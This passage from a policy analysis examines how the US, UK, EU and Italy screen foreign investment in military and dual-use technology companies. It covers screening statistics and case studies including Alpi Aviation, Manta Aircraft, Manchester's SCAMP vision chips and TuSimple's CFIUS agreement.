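The committee opened an investigation into 114 of the 207 notices (55 per cent). Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, mostly because officials had found a security risk and the parties wanted more time to consider the proposed conditions. The parties abandoned three of the other ten deals for commercial reasons, and seven after the committee either found no conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions they would not accept. In two more cases, the President prohibited the purchase and ordered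 the buyer to sell.

CFIUS reports mitigation on 25 notices, but it cleared only 15 under a mitigation agreement. In most of the other ten, the parties abandoned the deal or the protections were temporary measures during the review. The committee's first examples of mitigation conditions are limits on transferring intellectual property, trade secrets or technical information. These limits matter most for know-how, but the committee doesn't publish how many agreements contain them.

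At the end of 2025, government agencies were monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions. They made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024 according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. The government shutdown that autumn may explain part of the drop. At the 2025 rate, each agreement or condition would get a visit about once every six years on average.

CFIUS counted 166 filings that involved American critical technology companies, almost half of the total. Japanese investors took part in 20 of them, French investors in 16 and Israeli investors in 15. Investors from China and the United Arab Emirates took part in eight each. A deal that the parties withdrew and refiled appears more than once in these counts.

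Only about a fifth of the 38 filings involving Chinese investors concerned critical technology. Chinese investors may be avoiding such companies because they expect a refusal. CFIUS also formally found that investors had twice failed to make a required filing in 2025, but it does not say where those investors came from.

The count of 166 probably misses some young companies. Government departments identified critical technology firms by comparing the filings with their own records. The State Department registers arms makers, but the Commerce Department has no register of makers of dual-use goods, so it searched its files for export licence applications and requests to classify a product. A start-up that sells drone navigation software only to American customers may never have submitted either. The looser export rules of August 2026 could also lower that year's count, even if foreign investors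 buy as many drone companies as before.

Some deals reach the committee only because officials find them. In 2025 CFIUS identified "thousands" of potential non-notified transactions. It examined 90 of them, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine, or about one in seven of the formal inquiries. In two other cases, the parties filed after officials contacted them but before a formal request. The report does not explain why officials examined only 90 of the thousands. Most of the others were probably harmless or outside the committee's jurisdiction. The thousands may not include small stakes in young software firms.

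### Britain

Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports that the British government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, 15 per cent more than the year before. Of these, 1,135 were mandatory and 147 voluntary. In the other 42, the buyers asked for approval retrospectively, when they could already have seen the company's technical files.

Officials reviewed 1,220 notified acquisitions during the year and called in 54 of them, according to Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*. They also called in six non-notified deals they found by monitoring the market. Ministers issued nine final orders, which block a deal or attach conditions to it, down from 17 the year before (Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026)). They blocked one acquisition and allowed the other eight with conditions. Typical conditions include limits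 on transferring intellectual property or data, according to Katten.

According to Knights' *The NSIA Annual Report*, defence companies accounted for 58 per cent of notifications, military and dual-use companies for 23 per cent and critical suppliers to government for 20 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one company can belong to several sectors. Artificial intelligence and advanced robotics were not among the top three sectors, so each accounted for no more than about 20 per cent.

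The shares differ among the deals that ministers called in, at 47 per cent for defence and 33 per cent for military and dual-use. A dual-use notification was therefore nearly twice as likely as a defence notification to lead to a call-in. Many of the defence contractors and subcontractors presumably have no know-how that a foreign army would want, while the dual-use companies all work with listed technology.

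### The European Union

National authorities in the EU handled 4,773 cases in 2025, up from 3,136 in 2024, according to the European Commission's sixth annual report as summarised in Gide's *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union*. Of the cases they formally screened, they cleared 87 per cent without conditions and 9 per cent with conditions, and prohibited about 1 per cent. The parties withdrew the remaining 3 per cent. These shares hardly changed from the year before, which the Commission takes as a sign that screening is becoming routine.

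The number of cases rose by about half, far more than foreign acquisitions in the EU, which grew by only 4 per cent in 2025. Bulgaria and Ireland began to apply their screening laws that year, and new laws can produce many harmless filings. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) points out that this had already happened in 2024, when Sweden's first full year of screening brought in large numbers of deals that turned out to be outside the law's scope or to pose no risk.

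EU governments also notify each other and the Commission of some cases. They did so 477 times in 2024, and 8 per cent of these cases, or about 38, needed an in-depth assessment, according to the European Commission's *Foreign direct investment screening continues to boost EU economic security* (2025). Artificial intelligence and quantum technology belong to a residual group that made up 26 per cent of the critical technologies in these cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released fifth annual report on screening of foreign direct investments*. At most about ten in-depth cases can therefore have concerned artificial intelligence that year, and it is unknown how many of those had anything to do with weapons.

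### Why the published rates differ

Commentators use "intervention rate" for at least three different things: the share of deals that officials examine in depth, the share they allow on conditions and the share they block. This can cause confusion, as British figures for the same year show. HSF Kramer (2026) puts the share of acquisitions cleared with no further action at 95.6 per cent; ministers called in the other 4.4 per cent. Paul Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* states that around 4 per cent of filings ended in remedies or prohibition, but that appears to be the call-in rate. There were nine final orders in 1,220 reviews, or 0.7 per cent.

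Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) gives a third figure, with 98.9 per cent of transactions proceeding without intervention. If only the nine orders counted as interventions, the figure would be 99.3 per cent, so Goodwin's figure probably also excludes some deals that the parties withdrew after a call-in.

The share of deals that screening stops depends just as much on the choice of denominator. In the United States, parties refiled 37 of the withdrawn notices within 2025, so the 207 notices represent only about 170 deals. Screening stopped about 5 per cent of those deals, counting the seven that parties abandoned over security and the two that the President prohibited. Including the 92 deals that CFIUS cleared on a declaration lowers the rate to about 3 per cent.

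| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US notices investigated | 114 of 207 notices | 55% |
| US notices with any mitigation | 25 of 207 notices | 12% |
| US notices cleared under a mitigation agreement | 15 of 207 notices | 7% |
| US notices that ended in a presidential prohibition | 2 of 207 notices | 1% |
| US deals prohibited or abandoned over security | 9 of about 170 deals | 5% |
| British acquisitions called in | 54 of 1,220 notified and reviewed | 4.4% |
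| British acquisitions allowed on conditions | 8 of 1,220 | 0.7% |
| British acquisitions blocked | 1 of 1,220 | 0.1% |
| EU cases cleared with conditions | Share of formally screened cases | 9% |
| EU cases prohibited | Share of formally screened cases | About 1% |

The two British rates for final orders are approximate because ministers may have called in some of those deals the year before or without a notification.

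CFIUS investigates more than half of its notices, while British ministers call in fewer than one in twenty notified deals. This gap does not necessarily mean that American officials are much more suspicious. Many American filings are voluntary, and parties can use a declaration for easy cases, so they have little reason to submit a full notice for a deal that nobody would question. In Britain, most notifications are mandatory, so officials also receive many for harmless deals.

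The share of French cases that receive conditions also depends on which decisions are counted. According to Gide, the French Treasury attached conditions to 49 per cent of the investments it found to be within its screening law in 2025. Only 167 of its 323 decisions concerned such investments, so the share of all decisions with conditions is about 25 per cent. Both figures are far above the EU average, so an investor's chance of a conditional clearance seems to depend a good deal on the country.

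### Where an autonomy company appears in the statistics

No government publishes a separate count of cases about military autonomy. CFIUS sorts American companies by a standard industry code, which the parties usually supply themselves. A firm that makes drones fly and recognise targets without a pilot could reasonably choose any of five:

- software publishing, with 20 notices in 2025;
- computer systems design, also with 20;
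- aerospace products and parts, with 13;
- scientific research and development, with 12;
- navigational, measuring, electromedical and control instruments, with nine.

Together these account for 74 of the 200 notices that were not about real estate, and most of the companies involved probably have nothing to do with drones. The aerospace group includes makers of airliner parts, and the instruments group includes makers of medical scanners. Aerospace notices rose from six in 2024 to 13 in 2025. Foreign investors may have become more interested in drones, or a few parties may have withdrawn and refiled. Outsiders can't check which, because the law requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with a few exceptions.

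Britain's categories for artificial intelligence and advanced robotics come closer, but they also cover factory robots and software that tracks shoppers.

### Reading deterrence from a low block rate

A low block rate could mean that screening deters dangerous buyers, but it could equally mean that officials fail to recognise them. Suppose that in each of two countries, a hundred foreign buyers want to take over companies for their military know-how. In the first country, ninety expect a refusal and drop their plans without filing, and officials block the other ten. In the second, all hundred file, and officials recognise and block only ten. If investors also file a thousand harmless deals in each country, the block rate is 1.0 per cent in the first and 0.9 per cent in the second. The annual reports would look almost the same, although ninety buyers got the know-how in the second country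 and none did in the first.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. British final orders fell from 17 to nine in 2025–26, while notifications rose. Dechert suggests that the government may be becoming more selective. But investors may also have stopped proposing the deals most likely to fail, and with numbers this small, chance could explain much of the fall.

The American withdrawals are better evidence of deterrence. In 2025, parties abandoned seven deals because of the committee's security concerns, or three to four for each deal that the President prohibited. Those seven had all been filed with the committee, and no official statistic records the deals that parties abandoned before filing.

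To judge how well officials recognise dangerous buyers, one would also need to know what happened after they cleared a deal. But CFIUS monitors only companies with mitigation agreements or conditions. If it clears a deal without either, it publishes nothing about where the target company's code and engineers went.

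## Deals that governments stopped or reversed

Police statements, court rulings and company filings give some idea of where the know-how went in a few refused deals. The fullest record is for Alpi Aviation, an Italian drone maker that Chinese state companies held for almost four years before Italy's government reversed the sale.

### Alpi Aviation

Corrado Rusalen and Moreno Stinat founded Alpi in 1999 near Pordenone, in north-eastern Italy. The company builds light aircraft, helicopters and unarmed drones, and in 2021 it had 24 employees and sales of about €3.7 million. Its Strix drone weighs 10 kilograms and sends back live video and infrared pictures. According to C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, a crew can set it up in eight minutes and launch it from a catapult, and the Italian Air Force has used it in Afghanistan. Alpi also researched military drones with Leonardo, Italy's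 state-controlled defence company.

Strix is a surveillance drone, not an autonomous weapon. A foreign owner could probably learn from Alpi how to fit cameras, radio links and flight controls into a small aircraft that soldiers can rely on. Builders of autonomous drones need that experience too.

In 2018 a Hong Kong company, Mars (HK) Information Technology, bought 75 per cent of Alpi. Mars was five months old and had no independent funds, according to the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police. Investigators traced it through a chain of holding companies to two Chinese groups: China Corporate United Investment Holding and CRRC Capital Holding, which belongs to the state train maker CRRC. Fonte, Amante and Jones (2022), in *Italy annuls sale of military drones firm to Chinese investors, sources say*, report that control of these groups lies with the management committee of a development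 zone in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, and SASAC, the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies.

Mars paid €3,995,000 for shares with a nominal value of €45,000. AFP's *Italian police raid drone firm 'illegally bought by China'* (2021) reported that investigators called the price vastly inflated. But the nominal value is weak evidence of that, because it is only the figure at which a company registers its share capital. The price valued all of Alpi at about €5.3 million, or one and a half times its 2021 sales. Italian investors who bought the company in 2025 agreed to pay about €4 million, plus up to €10.9 million if it met targets for orders and sales.

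Police said that Alpi's new owners intended to move production to Wuxi and had bought the company "exclusively for the acquisition of its technological and production know-how, including military". According to Decode39's *Italian drone maker under investigation after Chinese takeover*, the owners never put the plan into formal company documents or asked the Italian ministries for permission. Alpi denied breaking the golden power or arms export rules. Its lawyers said the sale was transparent and the price reflected the company's real value.

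Officials should have been able to find this deal without a police investigation. Alpi supplied the armed forces and was on the Defence Ministry's register of arms companies, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Droni militari italiani venduti ai cinesi, Guardia di Finanza scopre la truffa*. The law required advance notice of the sale, but Alpi told the ministry two years afterwards, and only because officials asked.

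Police came across the Alpi sale while investigating La Comina, an airfield on military land near the American air base at Aviano, where Alpi operated under cover of a flying club that presented itself as a non-profit. In March 2021 they also searched a company near Pordenone over suspected sales to Iran. ANSA's *Drone parts co raided over Iran embargo breach* (2021) already described that company as Hong Kong-owned. In September police announced that six managers, three Italian and three Chinese, were suspected of breaking the arms export and golden power laws. By then, the Defence Ministry had known of the new shareholder for about a year.

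Mario Draghi's government annulled the sale on 10 March 2022. Its decree gave Mars one year to give up the stake. In the meantime Mars kept its financial rights but could not vote, and any shareholder resolution that depended on its votes was void. The decree also required Chinese nationals to leave the board.

The government considered imposing conditions instead but decided that they would not be enough. In its report on golden power cases in 2022, quoted by the Italian news site Decode39, it argued that monitoring them would have been "extremely onerous, if not prohibitive, as well as particularly invasive". This is striking, because the factory had only two dozen employees and was on Italian soil, so inspectors could have visited whenever they liked. Presumably the difficulty was that inspectors can't easily see know-how being passed on.

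In July 2022 the government dropped the fine for failing to notify, so the main penalty for hiding the purchase was having to sell. Decode39 puts the maximum fine at €280 million. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, about €8 million here, but also sets a minimum of 1 per cent of turnover. The €280 million figure therefore presumably takes the turnover of the Chinese groups into account.

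### How the old owner stayed involved

To reverse the sale, Mars transferred its 75 per cent stake on 26 June 2023, three months after the deadline, to Stinat, who already owned 16.5 per cent. But Stinat pledged the shares to Mars as security for a debt, so Mars could claim them or have them sold if Stinat did not pay. The price Stinat owed depended on what a later buyer would pay.

Decode39, whose sister site obtained the notarial deeds, concluded that Mars would keep control of Alpi. That may overstate Mars's control, because a pledge contract can leave the voting rights with the shareholder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises lenders in Italy that they must still notify the government of a pledge if it gives them voting rights from the start, and perhaps also if it lets them veto strategic decisions.

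The resale terms gave Mars influence. RedFish LongTerm Capital, a Milan holding company, had been interested in Alpi but withdrew because it received no guarantees about Alpi's defence contracts. If RedFish returned, it would pay a fixed sum plus an amount that depended on drone contracts. Stinat could sell to anyone else only with Mars's consent. If nobody bought Alpi within two years, or three in some circumstances, Stinat and Mars would agree on a price or ask an expert to set one. Mars, which the Italian government had ordered out, thus apparently still stood to gain from Alpi's drone sales.

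Italy's armed forces meanwhile kept buying from Alpi. A €15 million framework agreement for the Strix-DF, a version for tactical operations and special forces, took effect on 31 January 2025, according to an Italian Defence Ministry procurement document. The ministry's *Nomina Commissione di Congruità offerta in quota non programmata* records a contract for six more systems in April. Mars still held its pledge at the time. The framework agreement may have made Alpi easier to sell, since uncertainty over defence contracts had deterred RedFish.

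In July 2025 a group of Italian investors that included Movinter, a RedFish subsidiary that makes train parts, signed a binding agreement to buy Stinat's 91.5 per cent stake in the Italian drone company. RedFish LongTerm Capital's *La controllata Movinter S.p.A. sigla in modalità club deal, con altri investitori* (2025) gives the conditions. The government had to refrain from using its golden power, and Mars, whose own purchase had been annulled more than three years earlier, had to consent to the sale and cancel its pledge.

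The sale closed on 2 October 2025, after the parties had met all the conditions. An Italian company called AAI now owns the whole of Alpi. RedFish LongTerm Capital's *La controllata Movinter S.p.A., in modalità club deal con altri investitori* (2025) lists AAI's shareholders:

| Shareholder | Share of AAI |
|---|---|
| Movinter | 24.9% |
| Kayak Family Office 2, an investment vehicle linked to RedFish's founders | 24.9% |
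| Friulia, the finance company of the Friuli-Venezia Giulia region | 24.9% |
| Corrado Rusalen, co-founder of Alpi | 15% |
| Sky Investments | 10.3% |

Alpi was still in the group's accounts at the end of 2025, according to RedFish LongTerm Capital's *Il Consiglio di Amministrazione approva il progetto di bilancio di esercizio* (2026).

### What happened to Alpi's knowledge

Alpi sent at least one complete drone to China, for a trade fair in Shanghai in November 2019, and described it to customs as a radio-controlled model aircraft. According to the police, the drone stayed there for more than a year. In that time, a competent team could have taken it apart, measured every component and reassembled it.

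Mars was the majority owner from 2018 until the decree of March 2022, so it could have asked for drawings, test reports and supplier lists at any time. Decode39 concludes that the know-how "irremediably ended up in Chinese hands".

Judging by the public evidence, Chinese companies probably have the design, because they had a drone and nearly four years of access. But the police did not publish a list of copied files or name any engineers who went to Wuxi to train a new team. Production stayed in Italy, and Rusalen has agreed to run it for another five years. The people who know why the design works therefore seem to have stayed with the company.

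The annulment could not recover the design, but it stopped later transfers. If the buyer had still owned the company in 2025, it would have seen the engineering work for the new Strix-DF contracts, the faults that Italian soldiers reported and the fixes. It could also have revived the move to Wuxi. An order to sell is therefore more useful when the product changes quickly. If an airframe stays much the same for ten years, the buyer already has most of what it wanted. Autonomy software that engineers retrain every few months goes out of date quickly, so a buyer that loses access loses much of the benefit, unless its own engineers have learned to develop the software further.

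### Manta Aircraft

Manta Aircraft is an Italian start-up that planned to develop a civilian aircraft, the ANN Plus. It had not yet registered any intellectual property for the project, but it could offer a partner technical and scientific know-how, which the partners would have turned into something patentable.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm names the Chinese partner as Shenyang Aviation Industry Group. Some reports call it Shenyang Aircraft, a name easily confused with that of the well-known Chinese fighter jet maker. The planned joint venture in China would have developed and built two prototypes. The Chinese partner would not have bought shares in Manta, so the government used the part of the golden power that covers a company's own transfers of strategic assets.

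The government vetoed the planned venture in October 2024. It was Italy's only veto that year, according to Decode39's *Italy’s sole 2024 veto targeted a Sino-Italian venture*. The regional administrative court in Rome upheld the veto, and so did the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, in a judgment published on 16 March 2026.

Decode39's *Italy's Golden Power goes outbound* sets out the Council's reasoning. The court treated the case as a transfer of know-how abroad and held that the government could stop it even though no foreigner was investing in Italy. If anything, Manta's lack of patents made the transfer more serious, because the partners would have developed the patentable product inside the Chinese venture. A capability that began in Italy could then have ended up under foreign control.

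The government also did not have to show that the aircraft had a military use. The court found it enough that such a use was "not impossible a priori", and pointed to civilian aircraft that armed forces had later adapted. It also reasoned that a government may refuse a deal if it cannot guarantee effective control. In this case all the work would take place in China, where Italy would have had trouble checking whether anybody kept to its conditions.

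The test for military use is very easy to meet, because almost any aircraft, or program that steers one, could in principle have a military use. A start-up could lose its funding over a danger nobody has shown to be likely. The court did say that the government's discretion must rest on objective legal criteria and that judges can fully review its decisions. But if possible military use is enough, the outcome will depend mostly on who the partner is and where the work takes place.

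Under a stricter test that required proof of military use, governments would usually act too late to keep know-how at home, because evidence of what a buyer will do with it tends to appear once the buyer has it. In the Alpi case, police could point to a drone in Shanghai and plans for a factory in Wuxi only because the transfer had already begun. However, governments that act before they have such proof will sometimes stop harmless projects.

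Manta's know-how did not go into the planned venture. The partners may have learned something from each other during the negotiations, and the veto could not undo that. But hearing an aircraft described in a meeting is much less useful than working together on a prototype for two years.

### The University of Manchester's vision chips

Engineers at the University of Manchester developed SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, two image sensors that also process the images they capture. An ordinary digital camera sends a full picture to a separate processor. Kim (2022), in *U.K. Blocks Chinese License for Image Sensor Technology in First Use*, explains that SCAMP has processors built into its pixels, so the chip can output an analysis of the scene instead of a raw image. This can save time and power, which are both scarce on a small drone. The developers said they aimed to enable "the next generation of autonomous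 robots".

The university agreed to license the technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a company that says it specialises in 3D rendering. The licence would have let the company develop, test, manufacture, use and sell products based on the chips. Nobody was required to notify the government of the agreement, and the government did not explain in its notices how ministers learned of it.

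On 20 July 2022 ministers blocked the licence. According to Kim, this was the first time the government had used its powers under the Act. The university would have kept ownership of the chips, but the Act also covers deals that grant only a right to use them. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) confirmed that the licence was a "trigger event", an acquisition that ministers can review.

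The department gave its reasons in only a few lines. It considered that the chips had dual-use applications and that someone could use them to build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten national security. It considered that the risk would arise when the intellectual property passed to Beijing Infinite Vision. Like the Italian court, the department relied on what the technology could do, and it did not say that the company had links to the Chinese military.

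In January 2023 ministers varied the order. The change clarified the university's obligations regarding its employees and let it share the technology in certain circumstances if the Secretary of State agreed, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023). The ban on the acquisition stayed in force.

The notice gives no reason for the variation, but know-how is hard to contain at a university, where researchers teach, publish, work with colleagues abroad and change jobs. An order strict enough to keep everything they know from one company could also interfere with their normal work. The variation allowed some of that work if a minister gave permission.

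The university and the company had already signed the licence, but the department's wording suggests that the intellectual property had not yet been transferred. The order therefore came in time to stop the transfer of the designs and the right to manufacture them. It couldn't withdraw any research that the Manchester team had already published. A scientific paper may show readers how such a chip works, but turning the idea into a reliable product takes much more.

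### Which deals governments refuse

All three cases involved a Chinese party, which fits a wider pattern, at least in Italy. Fonte and colleagues counted six foreign deals that Italy blocked between 2012 and March 2022, and five of them involved Chinese bidders. But Romano, in *The government uses Golden Power and blocks the deal*, also describes an Italian decree against the sale of 70 per cent of Tekne, an electronic warfare and cybersecurity company, to the American firm Nuburu.

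Tekne was growing fast but short of cash, and had laid off workers for six months. If a government refuses a foreign owner in such a case, the company still needs money. If no other investor comes forward, the engineers may leave, and some may go abroad. The government would then lose part of the team's knowledge even though it had prevented the transfer of the working team.

Italy refuses a deal only when it thinks conditions cannot adequately reduce the risk. Companies submitted 903 full notifications in 2025, according to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri's *Relazione annuale alle Camere in materia di poteri speciali sugli assetti societari* (2026), the government's annual report to parliament. Officials imposed conditions in 44 cases and refused two foreign investments. A refusal therefore depends on whether officials think anyone could enforce conditions, as well as on how dangerous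 the technology is. In the Alpi case the government thought it could not enforce conditions even in Italy, and in the Manta case it would have had to enforce them in China.

The deals involved small sums. Mars bought control of a military drone maker for less than €4 million, and the Manchester deal was a licence from a university. A screening law that covered only large acquisitions would have missed both. Small deals are also easy to overlook, so governments may act late. Italy acted on Manta before the joint work began and could keep the know-how out of the venture with a single decision. It acted on Alpi almost four years after the sale and needed another three and a half years to remove Mars completely.

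## Deals that went ahead, with and without conditions

Officials in Britain, Italy and the United States attach conditions to more deals than they block. Outsiders can seldom tell whether the conditions work, because governments rarely publish them in full and companies have little reason to admit a lapse. TuSimple, a self-driving truck company in San Diego, is an exception. A boardroom fight, a shareholder lawsuit and leaked internal messages revealed much of what happened after the company signed an agreement with the American government.

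### TuSimple's Chinese investor

Mo Chen and Xiaodi Hou founded TuSimple in 2015 to automate long-haul freight. The company said its trucks could detect objects 1,000 metres away and plan 35 seconds ahead. In December 2021 one of them drove 80 miles in Arizona without a human driver. An army could use similar software to run supply convoys without drivers, though the trucks themselves are not weapons.

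In 2017 Sun Dream, a subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Sina, bought preferred shares in TuSimple. Sina's head, Charles Chao, later joined TuSimple's board with a second Sun Dream director, and Sun Dream agreed to give TuSimple a $100 million convertible loan. Sun Dream owned 20 per cent of TuSimple when the company went public in April 2021 at a valuation of $8.5 billion. It sold about $270 million of its shares in the offering and kept the rest.

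When Sun Dream first invested in TuSimple, Congress had not yet passed the 2018 reform that brought non-controlling stakes under review. CFIUS investigated TuSimple in 2021, around the time of its public offering, when Sun Dream had been a shareholder for about four years.

### The February 2022 agreement

TuSimple and the government signed a national security agreement on 18 February 2022. FreightWaves' *US takes limited oversight of TuSimple as foreign investment probe ends* sets out the terms that the company disclosed. A later court filing by lawyers for two shareholders, Bottini & Bottini's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), adds some detail. The main terms were these:

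- TuSimple would limit access to certain data and adopt a technology control plan, which is a set of rules on who may see which technical information.
- It would appoint a security officer, and a security director to chair a new government security committee of the board.
- The committee would have to approve any release of protected information.
- The company would report regularly to the government agencies that monitored the agreement.
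- Sun Dream would buy no more shares. Its two directors would leave the board when their terms ended in June 2022, and it would not nominate replacements.

TuSimple's chief legal officer told Bloomberg News that the restricted information included source code and algorithms, which the company had to keep from its division in China. The chief executive, Cheng Lu, called the outcome "a clean bill of health from the U.S. government".

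The agreement left TuSimple's Chinese division in place. It treated Sun Dream mostly as an investor, limiting its shares and removing its directors. But an investor without directors can still learn what a company knows if the company chooses to share it, and TuSimple had business partners in China who wanted its technical data.

### The transfers to Foton

About a week after the signing, TuSimple sent a large set of data to Foton, a truck maker that is part of China's state-owned BAIC Group. The Wall Street Journal reported this in May 2025 after seeing hundreds of pages of company correspondence. According to OODA Loop's *The Self-Driving Truck Startup That Siphoned Trade Secrets to Chinese Companies*, which reproduces the start of the Journal's article, Foton was asking for data from TuSimple's test drives around Texas. "They want a lot of details," a US-based employee told a colleague.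 Daily Caller News Foundation's *EV Startup Promised To Cut China Ties* reports that the material also included design plans and hardware schematics.

The transfers reportedly continued for up to six months, until TuSimple's deadline for complying with the agreement. CFIUS later reviewed them and found no formal breach, according to EVMagz's summary of the Journal's findings.

By contrast, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) wrote in a letter to the Attorney General that TuSimple had shared source code and other technology with Chinese state-linked firms "in blatant disregard" of the agreement, and urged the Justice Department to investigate. Hawley relied on the press reports. He also asked the department which activities the agreement covered, which suggests that he had not seen its terms either.

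CFIUS is probably right that TuSimple did not break their agreement, since CFIUS wrote it and knows which duties were in force at the time. But if so, the agreement itself allowed a state-owned Chinese company to receive the kind of material the government wanted to protect, a problem that better enforcement would not fix.

It is harder to say how much Foton learned. Test data and schematics help with integration and testing. For example, a log of thousands of miles in Texas shows where the sensors failed and under what conditions, which a truck maker can use to decide where to mount its own cameras and which parts need a backup. But test data and schematics are not a working self-driving system, and nobody has shown publicly that Foton built one from them.

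### Why a grace period is risky

A government has good reasons to give a company time to comply. TuSimple had engineers in two countries, and some of them presumably used the same files and tools. To separate the two groups, it had to classify its data, change access rights, hire a security officer and find a director whom the government would accept. A company that had to do all this immediately might have to stop work.

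A gradual deadline works badly for know-how, though. If a government gives a company six months to stop sharing designs, the recipient keeps every design it receives in that time. A partner that used to ask for data only as it needed them also has a reason to ask for everything before the deadline.

Officials could avoid much of this by separating the two kinds of duty. A company may need months to build a secure network, but it can stop sending technical files to a named list of foreign partners on the day it signs. CFIUS can already impose such limits through interim orders while a review is open. In 2019 it fined a company $750,000 for breaking one, partly because the company had failed to restrict access to protected data. A ban on transfers to Foton from the first day would have slowed some legitimate joint work, but the government had already decided that such work carried a security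 risk.

### How the security committee stopped working

The agreement had a second weakness, which was that TuSimple's founders could dismiss the people who were supposed to watch over it.

In March 2021 Mo Chen had founded another company, Hydron, to make hydrogen-powered trucks that could take self-driving software. Hydron had significant operations in China. TuSimple's audit committee found that employees had done less than $300,000 worth of work for Hydron during paid hours in 2021. In 2022 TuSimple also shared confidential information with Hydron and its partners before they signed a non-disclosure agreement, and without telling the government security committee. TuSimple did not know whether Hydron had passed the information on, and could not determine the information's value.

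The board dismissed Hou as chief executive on 30 October 2022 over these dealings. Hou denied any wrongdoing. According to FreightWaves' *TuSimple details reasons for firing CEO in SEC filing*, he had also been a member of the government security committee. The company's chief executive was therefore one of the people responsible for approving its release of protected information.

Chao's company, Sina, was also backing Hydron. Bloomberg Law's *Saga of Chinese Trucking Firm Exposes US National Security Gaps* (2025) describes a dinner in San Diego in June 2022, the month Chao was due to leave TuSimple's board, at which he showed TuSimple's chief executive an advertisement on his phone for a self-driving truck from Hydron. The agreement could end Chao's role as a director of TuSimple, but he could still invest in a company run by one of TuSimple's founders.

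In November, Hou and Chen used their combined votes to remove all four independent directors. Hou, the only director left, appointed Chen and Lu to the board. FreightWaves' *Cheng Lu returns as CEO at TuSimple; independent directors dumped* quotes a filing in which TuSimple acknowledged that nobody had been assigned to the government security committee. About five weeks later, TuSimple named Michael Mosier as its new security director, after CFIUS had raised no objection to him.

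CFIUS eventually settled with TuSimple. The company said the settlement covered the vacancies in its security posts and "questions about the transfer of certain intellectual property", and that the company admitted no fault, according to Self Drive News' *TuSimple reaches agreement on CFIUS investigation*. Hawley puts the payment at $6 million. The committee's public list of penalties has an entry from 2024 with almost the same facts. In that case, majority shareholders removed every independent director, which left the security director's post vacant and the security committee defunct. The entry does not name the company and gives the penalty as $8.5 million. If it is about TuSimple, a partial waiver could explain the difference, since CFIUS agreed in another case that it might waive part of a penalty.

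CFIUS determined that the company had breached its agreement by leaving nobody to oversee compliance. It published no finding on the possible transfer of intellectual property to third parties, and closed the investigation as part of the settlement. A vacancy on a board committee is easy to prove from a company's own filings, but to prove that protected know-how reached a third party, officials have to show what was in the files, that the agreement covered them and who received them.

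### A court steps in

TuSimple laid off most of its American staff in stages and announced in December 2023 that it was winding down its U.S. business to focus on Asia. Two shareholders, Norman and Judith Wilhoite, sued the founders and Hydron that month because they feared the remaining trade secrets would leave the country with the company.

In January 2024, a federal judge in San Diego granted the plaintiffs a 45-day temporary restraining order. It barred TuSimple and the other defendants from violating the national security agreement and from giving trade secrets to Hydron or to anyone outside the United States, including TuSimple's own Chinese businesses. The evidence was circumstantial. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2024) notes that Hydron had announced its trucks were "autonomous ready"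 twenty months after its founding, while TuSimple had worked on its technology for more than seven years. TuSimple replied that Hydron only made trucks, which could run anyone's software. The judge did not decide who was right, but found the questions serious enough to stop any transfers for the time being.

Almost two years after the signing, two private investors from Hawaii had to ask a court to make TuSimple keep its promises to the government, although CFIUS can seek such an order itself. The parties agreed in December 2024 to settle the shareholders' case for $42.5 million and changes to the company's governance, according to BLB&G's *Wilhoite, et al. v. Hou, et al*, a summary by another of the plaintiffs' law firms. The $42.5 million is about seven times what Hawley reports TuSimple paid to settle with CFIUS.

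TuSimple is now called CreateAI and has turned to animation. Hou went on to found Bot Auto, a self-driving truck company in Texas, and CreateAI sued it for using TuSimple's trade secrets. A Texas court refused an injunction, and CreateAI appealed. Bot Auto's *Brief of Appellee* (2025) argues that the company started afresh with a newer type of neural network and open-source tools that did not exist when TuSimple built its system. Bot Auto has an obvious interest in making this argument, but if it is even partly true, the software that the 2022 agreement protected was becoming outdated within three years, and Hou's experience was worth more than the old code.

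### What happens when companies break their conditions

TuSimple's case is unusual mainly in how much the public knows about it. CFIUS issued only two civil penalties between 1975 and 2022, according to the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*. It imposed seven more in 2023 and 2024, and its published list shows several ways an agreement can fail.

In one case, the parties failed to put sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when the deal closed, as their agreement required. The foreign buyer could therefore have gained access to assets the agreement was meant to keep from it. The parties paid up to $18 million, and the buyer agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary. In two other cases, foreign owners missed the deadline for selling their stakes. The penalties were $100,000 and $200,000, small enough that a determined buyer might accept them in exchange for more time.

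T-Mobile US, whose main owner is Deutsche Telekom of Germany, received the largest penalty, $60 million. It had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had not reported some of the incidents promptly. Buyers from allied countries can therefore also face strict conditions and break them.

CFIUS punishes some breaches with only a letter. Its examples include a company that failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property and another that didn't keep protected information on a separate network. It says these letters generally go to first-time offenders whose mistakes were inadvertent, limited in scope and unlikely to cause harm. That policy is sensible for most breaches, and it encourages companies to report their own mistakes. But officials may find it hard to judge the harm when a breach involves know-how.

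### Ghost Robotics and Boston Dynamics

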